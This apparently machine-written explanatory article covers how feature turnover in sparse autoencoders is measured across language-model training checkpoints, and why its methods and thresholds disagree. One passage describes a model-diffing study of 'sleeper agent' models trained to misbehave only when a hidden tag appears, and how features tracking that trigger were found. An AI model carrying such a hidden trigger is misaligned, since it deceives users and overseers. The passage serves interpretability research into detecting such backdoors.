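# Feature turnover in sparse autoencoders: what it measures during training, and when it disagrees with behaviour

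## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what is feature turnover?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into many parts, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Feature turnover is the share of those features that appear, disappear or are replaced between two points in the larger model's training. Researchers treat turnover as a sign that the model has changed how it represents things, which may or may not affect what it writes.

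### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on the token, the text before it and the model's weights at that stage of training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from a running total called the residual stream and adds the result back. Most of the SAEs relevant here work on the residual stream, often near the middle of the network.

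Each number in an activation is called a "neuron". Interpreting neurons one at a time, by looking for the inputs that make each one large, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from a high value on such a neuron.

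One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

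Models can benefit from superposition because rare features are seldom active at the same time. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, an active feature makes features with overlapping directions look slightly active too, which is called interference. It is less certain how far the toy result applies to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call superposition a hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons.

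The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for representations of this kind, one could apply a random invertible transformation to the whole space, undo it in the weights that read from the space, and get an identical model whose coordinates look totally different. This matters when comparing two stages of training, because the numbers in an activation can all change while the model computes exactly the same thing.

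### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, then one can try to recover the list. An SAE does this with two matrices. The encoder turns an activation into feature strengths, and the decoder turns the feature strengths back into an activation. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, favour, the equations are

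$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and z is a vector of n feature strengths, with n usually much larger than d. The vector b_pre is a constant offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so exactly k features can contribute on any token. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The full set of learned features is called the SAE's dictionary.

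An older version, which Bricken and colleagues used, limits the number of active features indirectly. Its encoder is z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its loss includes a term λ‖z‖₁ that penalizes the total strength of active features. This penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also shrinks the strengths of the features that do fire, which is one reason Gao and colleagues give for preferring TopK.

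In a small example, each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has four features, and k = 2. The offset is zero and each encoder row equals the matching decoder direction, so a feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. The model has just processed a plural noun inside program code, and the activation is x = (3.4, 3.7, 2).

| Feature | Decoder direction | Score | After TopK |
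|---|---|---|---|
| A, "program code" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.00 | 5 |
| B, "plural noun" | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2 |
| C, "legal text" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.52 | 0 |
| D, "a date" | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.62 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). It differs from the true activation by (0.4, −0.3, 0), for a loss of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Feature C gets a positive score although the text has nothing to do with law. TopK removes this interference, whereas a ReLU encoder would need a negative bias to do the same.

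Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained on the base version of GPT-4o, has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and even that left out a good deal. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can change without any feature changing.

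Counting features is harder in a large dictionary because many entries stop firing during the SAE's own training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of entries were dead in this way when they took no countermeasures, and 7 percent in their largest SAE when they did. A dead entry is a by-product of fitting the SAE, so it should not count as a feature that the language model has lost.

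A good reconstruction does not prove that the model is "made of" the features in its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether features are fundamental parts of a model or a convenient description after the fact. The question matters in practice when comparing dictionaries, because the description can change without the model changing.

### One feature, two properties

In the example, the encoder row and the decoder direction of each feature were the same vector. In a trained SAE they are separate weights, and either can change without the other. The encoder determines which tokens a feature fires on and how strongly, which we call its firing pattern. The decoder direction determines what the feature then contributes to the activation, and so affects what later layers compute from it.

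Suppose that later in training feature A still fires only on program code, but its direction has moved from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.8, −0.6, 0). Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it is 0. An analyst who tracks features by direction would report that one feature disappeared and another appeared, while an analyst who tracks them by firing pattern would report no change. The reverse is also possible. If the encoder row changed but the direction stayed the same, the feature could start to fire on mathematical formulas.

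In real training runs, too, a feature's decoder direction can change while its firing pattern stays much the same. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs at seven stages of two small language models and followed about 50 long-lived features in each. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the features' firing patterns already resembled their final form, while their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones. The early settling of the firing patterns is partly a result of selection, because the study chose features whose firing patterns persisted, but the late settling of the directions is not. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, reached a similar result with a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on several models or stages of training at once so that they share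 one list of features. Their crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern for all of training and a separate direction for each stage. For most features, the directions before and after roughly step 1,000 were nearly at right angles.

A feature's firing pattern can also change during training. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed 256 randomly chosen features, identifying each by its position in the list. Some fired on the same token throughout, while others switched to a different token or broadened from a single token to a concept such as user authentication. An unchanged position is therefore weak evidence that the feature is still the same one.

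### Turnover, drift and strength

These studies compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Much of the research uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. Each training run, whether for the language model or the SAE, also has a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. For SAEs that share can be large, because SAEs trained separately on the same model may not learn the same features.

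Turnover compares the dictionaries, or the active parts of one dictionary, at two checkpoints. A rule determines which earlier features correspond to which later ones. An earlier feature without a partner has died, and a later feature without a partner was born. When a new feature takes the place of one that died, the pair is a replacement. Suppose ten features are alive at each checkpoint and the rule pairs seven of them. Then three died and three were born. The same change gives a turnover of 30 percent if we divide the deaths by the original ten features, or 46 percent if we divide the births and deaths together by the thirteen distinct features.

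Drift is gradual change in a feature that still counts as the same one. Its direction may turn a little, or it may start to fire on a few more tokens. In the mildest case, a change in strength, the feature keeps its tokens and direction but contributes more or less than before. In practice, a threshold determines whether a feature has weakened or died. Ge and colleagues measure how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector there, and count the feature as alive while that length exceeds 0.3. Under such a rule, a feature that fades from 0.31 to 0.29 has died, although it barely changed, while one that fades from 0.9 to 0.4 has only weakened.

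Researchers use different terms for changes in features, and sometimes use the same term differently. Xu and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change in the direction of individual features, and they find that it continues after a feature's meaning has formed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use it to mean a rotation of the entire representation during fine-tuning that reflects no important difference. This rotation is the harmless change of coordinates described above, and it would make every feature appear to move at once. Other papers write about the "overlap" of feature sets or the "stability" of features, or say that features emerge, persist and disappear. These terms refer to related but not identical quantities.

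"Turnover" can mean different things even within a single paper. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a base model further. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct final answers. Shi, Han and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning drives "substantial feature turnover", because the resulting model has many features that the base model lacks and has lost others that the base model had. A few pages later, they describe reinforcement learning as showing "sustained feature turnover", but there they compare successive checkpoints by counting how many of the 50 most distinctive features at one checkpoint are still among the top 50 at the next. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has high turnover in the first sense and low turnover in the second,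 while the reverse is true of reinforcement learning.

### Behaviour, and why anyone looks past it

Overt behaviour is what an observer can record from a model's outputs alone, such as benchmark accuracy, prediction loss, and how often the model refuses requests or gives misaligned answers. These measures differ greatly in how finely they register change, so whether behaviour appears to have changed can depend on which one is used. For example, suppose a test asks which of two verb forms fits a sentence, and a model's probability on the right form rises from 60 to 95 percent. Its prediction loss falls, but its accuracy stays the same because it already preferred the right form.

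One reason to want an internal measure as well is that scores show when a model acquired an ability but not how. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked how three open models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. In one of them, OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of training, while activations in the middle layer went on changing up to 3 trillion. Agreement is a narrow test, and the model was surely still learning other things during that stretch, so the result does not show that its treatment of agreement was being reworked. [passive placeholder]

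A second reason is that behaviour can stay hidden.

The model-diffing note by Bricken and colleagues studies "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave only when a particular tag appears in the prompt. Without the tag, they behave like ordinary assistants. The team looked for features whose directions had turned sharply and found some that tracked the tag. When they artificially activated one of these, the model misbehaved without the tag. But the search also picked out features related to the sleeper-agent text in a model that had never learned the behaviour, so a feature that has moved needs further investigation before it can count as a finding.

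### From finished models to checkpoints

The first SAE studies of language models, by Huben and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, examined fully trained models, as did Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on GPT-4. Researchers then began comparing features across models and checkpoints. In October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder, and at the end of that year Xu and colleagues followed SAE features through the checkpoints of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In May 2025, *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used SAEs to find when concepts emerge across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2025) traced the features of a one-layer model as it was adapted to new kinds of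 text. That September, Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to pretraining. By April 2026, Shi and colleagues were applying them to reinforcement learning.

*Correction: in the paragraph on OLMo-1B, the bracketed words "passive placeholder" are a drafting slip and should be deleted.*

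## How is feature turnover computed?

Researchers use four methods to decide which features at two checkpoints count as the same. They can apply one dictionary unchanged to every checkpoint, gradually retrain one dictionary as the model changes, train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and match the features, or train a crosscoder on all the checkpoints together. Only the separate dictionaries need explicit matching. With the other methods, features at the same position in the dictionary count as the same, which is convenient but builds in assumptions about what can change.

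### A frozen dictionary

In the simplest procedure, researchers train an SAE on one checkpoint and run the activations of all the others through it. The encoder rows and decoder directions stay fixed, so feature 12 is the same feature everywhere by definition. Only its firing can change. Let p_i(t) be the share of tokens in a fixed sample on which feature i fires at checkpoint t. With a cut-off ε, the active features and the shares that die and are born between checkpoints t and t′ are

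$$A_t = \{\, i : p_i(t) \ge \varepsilon \,\}, \qquad \text{died} = \frac{|A_t \setminus A_{t'}|}{|A_t|}, \qquad \text{born} = \frac{|A_{t'} \setminus A_t|}{|A_{t'}|}.$$

A frozen dictionary has no entry for features the model learns after the checkpoint on which the SAE was trained. Part of the new content ends up in the reconstruction error, and part of it makes existing features fire on unrelated tokens. Training the SAE on the final checkpoint instead leaves the dictionary without entries for features that the model had early and lost later, so those deaths are not counted.

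A frozen dictionary also fails when the model keeps a feature but changes its direction. Suppose that, in the four-feature example from the previous section, the model's direction for program code changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.8, −0.6, 0). A token of program code at strength 5 now has the activation (4, −3, 0). Feature A, "program code", scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, while feature C, "legal text", scores 3.2 and feature D, "a date", scores 1.8. With k = 2, TopK keeps C and D. Judging by the active features alone, an analyst would conclude that a code feature had died and that legal text and dates had appeared, although the model still represents program code. The problem shows up in the reconstruction loss, which rises from 0.25 in the original example to 5.99. Turnover figures from a frozen dictionary therefore mean little without the reconstruction loss at each checkpoint.

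### A chain of warm-started SAEs

A dictionary can follow such a rotation if researchers keep training it. In SAE-Track, the procedure of Xu and colleagues, the first SAE starts from random weights and learns from the first checkpoint. Each later SAE starts from the finished weights of the one before and trains on the activations of the next checkpoint. This is called a warm start. A feature counts as the same if it has the same position in the list, and its drift is the cosine similarity between its decoder direction d_i at checkpoint t and at the final checkpoint T:

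$$\cos_i(t, T) = \frac{d_i(t) \cdot d_i(T)}{\lVert d_i(t) \rVert \, \lVert d_i(T) \rVert}.$$

The warm start saves a lot of computation. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. Their schedule has nearly 60 SAEs, for a total of about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each were trained from scratch on 300 million.

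Xu and colleagues justify the chain by arguing that activations change gradually. They prove that one training step moves an activation by at most ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is a bound on the size of the gradient, and L is a bound on how fast activations change with the weights. But the later SAEs in their schedule are 5,000 training steps apart, so the bound on movement between them is 5,000 times as large. They acknowledge that real checkpoints fall short of continuous tracking, and they present SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop, without promising that each feature can be followed strictly from start to finish.

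Each position in the list is a slot, and every slot lasts for the whole chain. If a feature disappears from the model and the SAE reuses its slot for something else, the chain records one feature that changed its meaning, where another procedure would record a death and a birth. To get turnover from the chain, an analyst has to add a rule, such as a minimum cosine similarity between neighbouring checkpoints, or read the text on which each feature fires most strongly and judge whether the meaning has changed.

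Warm starts can also make features look more stable than they are. An SAE that starts with the previous checkpoint's directions may keep them because they still work, even if an SAE trained from scratch would have found others. Xu and colleagues tested one version of this by running the chain backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found that features formed and aligned in much the same way. That makes it unlikely that the early SAEs had used up the available slots. It is weaker evidence against inertia in general, because the backward chain also inherits its weights at every step. A later section describes the null step, a control that measures how far an SAE moves when the model has not changed. The chain can also break. In a small GPT-2 that Xu and colleagues studied, the activations became almost identical in direction early in training, and tracking across that point was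 unreliable.

In their note on stage-wise diffing, Bricken and colleagues apply the same idea to a single fine-tuning run and add a control for the data. Fine-tuning also brings in new text, and a dictionary retrained on new text will adapt to it even if the model is the same. So they retrain the original dictionary along two routes, introducing the fine-tuning data before switching to the fine-tuned model on one and after switching on the other. Both routes end with the fine-tuned model processing a mixture that includes the fine-tuning data.

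Each feature has two cosines, one per route, comparing its direction before and after the second half of that route. The data-first cosine isolates the effect of the new model, because the new data were introduced in the first half, and the model-first cosine isolates the effect of the new data. A feature becomes a candidate only if both cosines are below 0.7, which means its direction turned by more than about 46 degrees each time. In the first experiment, 169 of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 features met this condition.

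This quantity is much narrower than turnover in general, because it excludes features that change with the model but not with the data, however far they turn. The method is designed to find a few features related to what the model learned in fine-tuning, and it needs the fine-tuning data to do so. A harmless rotation of the whole representation could still distort the results, because it would lower every cosine.

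### Independent SAEs, matched afterwards

Training each SAE from scratch avoids any false stability that comes from inherited weights. Stecher and colleagues do this for every checkpoint and layer they study, training 56 SAEs across seven checkpoints, four layers and two models. Position 12 in one dictionary then has no relation to position 12 in another, so the analyst has to work out which features correspond.

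They compare firing patterns. Both checkpoints process the same sample S of 20,000 tokens, and a_u(s) is the strength with which feature u fires on token s, with ā_u its average. For a feature u at the earlier checkpoint and v at the later one, the similarity is the Pearson correlation

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)(a_v(s) - \bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{s \in S} (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s \in S} (a_v(s) - \bar a_v)^2}}.$$

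The correlation between two features' activations is 1 if they rise and fall together across the sample and about 0 if they are unrelated. It depends only on firing patterns, so rotating the model's coordinates does not affect it, provided that both SAEs find the same features. Changing a feature's decoder direction does not affect it either, so a feature can take on a new role in later computation and still count as stable.

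Next, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This can give a different answer from pairing the most similar features first. Suppose two earlier features, u₁ and u₂, have these correlations with two later ones:

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| u₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If we pair the best match first, u₁ goes with v₁, which leaves u₂ with v₂, for a total correlation of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs u₁ with v₂ and u₂ with v₁, for a total of 1.5. Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. Under that rule, turnover is 50 percent with the first method, because one of the two features is lost, and zero with the Hungarian algorithm.

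This study counts a feature as alive if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of the sample, or 100 tokens. Live features without an accepted match count as births or deaths. The study identifies long-lived features by their lineages, which are unbroken chains of accepted matches.

If a feature for program code splits into separate features for Python and C, one-to-one pairing lets at most one of them continue its lineage, and the other appears as new. The tokens a feature fires on can also change gradually within a lineage. For example, a feature might fire on 100 tokens and, at each checkpoint, keep 51 of them and replace the other 49. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is just above 0.5, so every match is accepted, but after two steps the feature may share only two tokens with the original.

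The larger difficulty is that a feature may go unmatched either because the model lost it or because the second SAE failed to find it. Stecher and colleagues repeated their work with other seeds and found that the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent. The size of the long-lived group therefore seems fairly stable, but we can't tell from this how many of the recorded births and deaths come from retraining the SAE.

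### From matches to a turnover figure

After scoring the pairs, researchers choose a threshold above which a pair counts as a match, and this choice can affect the measured turnover as much as anything in the model. Suppose two dictionaries have 10 features each, and the ten best pairs have correlations of 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the number of matches from six to four.

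With M matches between dictionaries of N₁ and N₂ features, the Jaccard distance divides the unmatched features by all the distinct ones:

$$D = 1 - \frac{M}{N_1 + N_2 - M}.$$

At the loose threshold there are 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 distinct features, and D = 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. At the strict threshold there are 16, and D = 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The share of earlier features that died is 0.40 at the loose threshold and 0.60 at the strict one. The same pair of dictionaries therefore has four defensible turnover figures between 40 and 75 percent, depending on the threshold and formula, and whether the model has changed is a separate question.

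The Jaccard distance also depends on the size of the dictionaries. If the earlier one has 10 live features, the later one has 20, and all 10 of the earlier features find partners, D is 0.50 even though no earlier feature has been lost. Deaths and births measure different things, so it is safer to report them separately.

Checkpoints are rarely evenly spaced, so researchers often divide by the number of training steps. With B births between steps t and t′, the birth rate is

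$$b(t,t') = \frac{B}{t' - t}.$$

Dividing births by the number of training steps puts intervals of different lengths on a common scale, but it understates turnover more for long intervals than for short ones. A feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints isn't counted, and this happens more often in long intervals. The number of births counted also can't exceed the number of live features. If a dictionary has 800 live features and all of them are new at every checkpoint, the rate is 0.8 births per step over 1,000 steps but 0.02 over 40,000, a fortyfold drop even though turnover was complete in both cases.

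Turnover totals also depend on what counts as one birth. In their event table, Stecher and colleagues count one birth event for each token on which a newborn feature fires, so a feature that fires on 500 tokens of the sample adds 500 events. Broad features therefore dominate the totals. For the smaller of their two models, the table has 1,288,000 birth events in the first 1,000 training steps and 154,000 in the next 9,000. The count falls by a factor of eight and the rate per step by a factor of 75.

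### Why rare features look new

Some studies match features by the set of tokens on which they fire and ignore how strongly. If T_u and T_v are the sets of tokens for features u and v, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_u \cup T_v|},$$

and one minus this value is the Jaccard distance between the two features. The formula is the one used above for dictionaries, applied to tokens in place of features. (Xu and colleagues use it in yet another way, to compare which features are active on two different tokens. Their values describe how similarly one SAE encodes the tokens and have no direct bearing on turnover.)

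The same threshold means different things for Jaccard similarity and correlation. If two rare features fire equally often and at a constant strength, and they share half of their tokens, their correlation is about 0.5 but their Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

More seriously, Jaccard matching makes rare features look new. Two unrelated features that each fire on a share p of all tokens will have a Jaccard similarity of about p/(2 − p) by chance. This is 0.18 for features that fire on 30 percent of tokens and 0.005 for features that fire on 1 percent. With a threshold of 0.1, chance overlap is enough to match two very common features but far too small to match two rare ones. A rare feature can also count as new because its closest match is broader. If one feature fires on 1 percent of tokens, and all of those are among the 12 percent on which another feature fires, the similarity is 1/12, or 0.08,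 which is below the threshold.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The paper proposes SAEs in which each decoder direction may use only d of the model's coordinates, which saves memory, and tests whether they learn different features from ordinary SAEs. Both kinds of SAE read the same layer of the same model, so no feature has appeared or disappeared, but the matching problem is the same as between checkpoints. A feature is "novel" if its highest Jaccard similarity with any feature of the ordinary SAE is below 0.1.

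At d = 7, the most restrictive setting, 85 percent of features were novel by this rule. To see how much of that was due to rarity, Mendoza-Smith replaced each feature's tokens with random sets of the same size and applied the rule again. Now 97 percent were novel. At d = 200 the figures were 60 percent for the real features and 100 percent for the random sets. The real features thus overlap with the ordinary SAE's features more than chance would predict, even though most of them fail the test. (The main text describes the observed share as above this baseline, but the figures in the paper's own appendix put it below.)

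The novel features were rarer, firing on a median of 0.8 to 1 percent of tokens, compared with 2.5 percent or more for features with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. Two ordinary SAEs that differed only in their seed had 68 percent novelty between them. So if a study used this rule with similar SAEs and found 68 percent turnover between checkpoints, that turnover would not be evidence that the model had changed.

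One remedy is to compare features with others that fire about equally often, or to report turnover separately for rare and common ones. Another is to check whether a "new" feature lies inside an old one. Stecher and colleagues use the containment index, |T_u ∩ T_v| / |T_u|, to arrange features into hierarchies. For the narrow feature in the example above, the index is 1, so the old feature already fired on all of its tokens.

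Correlation matching is also less reliable for rare features. A feature that fires on only 100 of 20,000 tokens, the study's minimum, gives a noisier estimate than one that fires on thousands, and independent SAEs may be less likely to learn the same rare features. These effects could explain part of the greater survival of broad features that Stecher and colleagues report, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so wide.

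### A crosscoder over checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one list of features for all checkpoints at once. For a token x, let a^θ(x) be the activation at checkpoint θ. In the version of Ge and colleagues, the encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint to get one set of feature strengths, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

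Here σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all checkpoints, plus a penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. If a feature isn't useful at a checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero, so the vector's length, or norm, can serve as a measure of the feature's presence. Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. They define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm is above 0.3.

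The crosscoder uses the same firing strengths for every checkpoint, so a change in which tokens a feature fires on has to appear as some other kind of change. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, but an early checkpoint represented the concept on only 25 of them. The early decoder vector applies to all 100 tokens, so its best-fitting length is a quarter of the full length. The crosscoder therefore records a narrow but strong feature as broad and weak. If the full length is 1, the early length of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.3, and the feature does not count as alive at that checkpoint. Alternatively, the crosscoder may use one feature for the original 25 tokens and another for the later 75, in which case the broadening looks like the birth of a new feature.

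Crosscoders also need a lot of memory and computation, both of which grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with all 20 of those before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. For the smaller model, with 768 numbers per activation and 98,304 features, the encoders and decoders together have about 4.8 billion weights, about thirty times as many as the model itself. Separate SAEs of the same size would have as many weights in total, but researchers can train them one at a time.

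To compare just two models, Shi and colleagues use a relative decoder norm. For feature k, with decoder vectors in the original model O and the tuned model T, it is

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert_1}{\lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(O)} \rVert_1 + \lVert W_{\text{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert_1}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, 1 means that only the tuned model has it, and 0 means that only the original does. Shi and colleagues highlight features above 0.8, whose norm in the tuned model is more than four times that in the original. A ratio has an advantage over a fixed threshold because doubling a feature's firing strengths and halving its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the ratio.

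Comparing two tuned models takes a further step, because a feature in one pairwise crosscoder has no fixed counterpart in another. Shi and colleagues train one crosscoder on the original, supervised and reinforcement-learning models together. For each feature, they divide each model's norm by the sum of all three. A feature with norms of 1, 4 and 1 has scores of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, so it belongs mainly to the supervised model.

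### When a shared feature looks specific to one model

The penalty that makes decoder norms informative can also distort them. Consider one concept that both models represent, with strength s in a given model, and let c be the strength that the crosscoder assigns to it there. With the simple penalty that Shi and colleagues use, and a penalty weight λ, the crosscoder minimizes (s − c)² + λc for each model. The solution is

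$$c = \max\!\big(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

Every strength shrinks by the same amount, and any strength at or below that amount becomes zero. When λ is 0.8, the amount is 0.4. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the original model and 1 in the tuned one. Its true relative norm is 1/1.4, or 0.71, so the feature is shared. But the crosscoder assigns strengths of 0 and 0.6, which gives a relative norm of 1. The feature is therefore counted as a birth, although it already existed and fine-tuning only made it 2.5 times as strong.

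A shared concept can also be split into two features, one with a decoder vector only in the original model and the other only in the tuned model. The penalty doesn't discourage this. It sums strength times norm over all features and models, so it is the same for one feature with two vectors as for two features with one vector each. The split may even improve the reconstruction if the models represent the concept on slightly different tokens. It then looks as though one feature disappeared and another appeared.

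An analyst can test for shrinkage by refitting a suspicious feature without the penalty. This means keeping its firing strengths f(x) and its direction u, scaled to length 1, and removing the contributions of all other features from each model's activations. What remains for model i is r_i(x), and the multiple of the direction that fits it best is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, u \cdot r_i(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

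In the example, β for the original model is 0.4 times β for the tuned one, which is the true ratio. The refit assumes that the direction is the same in both models, so it can miss a feature that has also rotated. To find split features, the analyst can look for pairs of features, one specific to each model, that fire on the same tokens.

Replacing the penalty with TopK addresses the cause, because weak features then do not shrink. TopK also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split takes up two of the k available places. A feature with a relative norm near 1 may still not be new, so individual cases still need checking.

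### Overlap between lists of top features

For their top-50 comparison, Shi and colleagues train a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint of the tuned model, paired with the original model, and rank its features by relative norm. For lists L_a and L_b of length k, the overlap is

$$O_k = \frac{|L_a \cap L_b|}{k}.$$

If both lists were k features drawn at random from the same n, they would share k²/n features on average. For two lists of 50, this is 0.61 features in a dictionary of 4,096, 0.15 in one of 16,384, and 0.03 in one of 98,304, so an overlap of even five features would be far above chance. The baseline is higher if only some features could plausibly make the lists. With 200 such features, it is 12.5 shared features, or 25 percent of each list.

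This calculation assumes that a given position refers to the same feature in both crosscoders. Shi and colleagues warn that this may not be true when the crosscoders are trained independently. Their overlap analysis compares five crosscoders for each training method, but their main description of it does not mention matching features between them. The high overlap they find for supervised fine-tuning suggests that the positions stayed at least partly aligned, since unaligned lists would share almost nothing. For reinforcement learning, overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is negligible, and the figures alone cannot distinguish real turnover from lost alignment.

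A top-50 list is also sensitive to small differences near the cut-off, unless a few features stand far above the rest. When hundreds of features have almost the same relative norm, a little noise in the crosscoder can change most of the list even though no feature has changed much. Shi and colleagues find far fewer extreme features after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, so the lists for reinforcement learning are probably more sensitive to this noise.

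### Costs and blind spots

The choice of procedure comes down to what an analyst can afford and which mistakes would do most harm to the claim at hand.

| Procedure | What makes a feature the same | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Its position, with fixed weights | One SAE, plus one pass over each checkpoint's activations | No slot for features missing from the checkpoint used for training; a rotation looks like mass death |
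| Warm-started chain | Its position, with inherited weights | One full SAE, then about a twentieth of the tokens or less for each later one | A reused slot passes for a surviving feature; inherited weights can exaggerate stability |
| Independent SAEs with matching | A similar firing pattern, above a chosen threshold | A full SAE for every checkpoint and layer, plus the matching | Differences between SAE training runs count as births and deaths; rare and split features look new |
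| Crosscoder | Its position, with one firing pattern for all checkpoints | All checkpoints in memory at once, with cost proportional to their number | Changes in firing look like changes in strength; weak or split features look specific to one model |

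## Why can two dictionaries disagree about the same model?

Differences between SAEs trained separately at two checkpoints are evidence of a change in the model only if each checkpoint has one best dictionary and training finds it or comes close. The two SAEs must also learn from comparable data and reach comparable quality. Otherwise, the dictionaries can differ even if the model hasn't changed.

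To test these assumptions, researchers can keep the model fixed and train the SAE twice. Whatever turnover they then measure comes from the SAEs.

### Two seeds, one model

Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this test on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained the SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the seed that set the starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

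Two SAEs trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had 131,000 features each and shared 30 percent of them. Later papers cite this figure, which comes from the largest model in the study. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, the share was 42 percent. Under this rule, retraining the Llama SAE would by itself look like 70 percent turnover.

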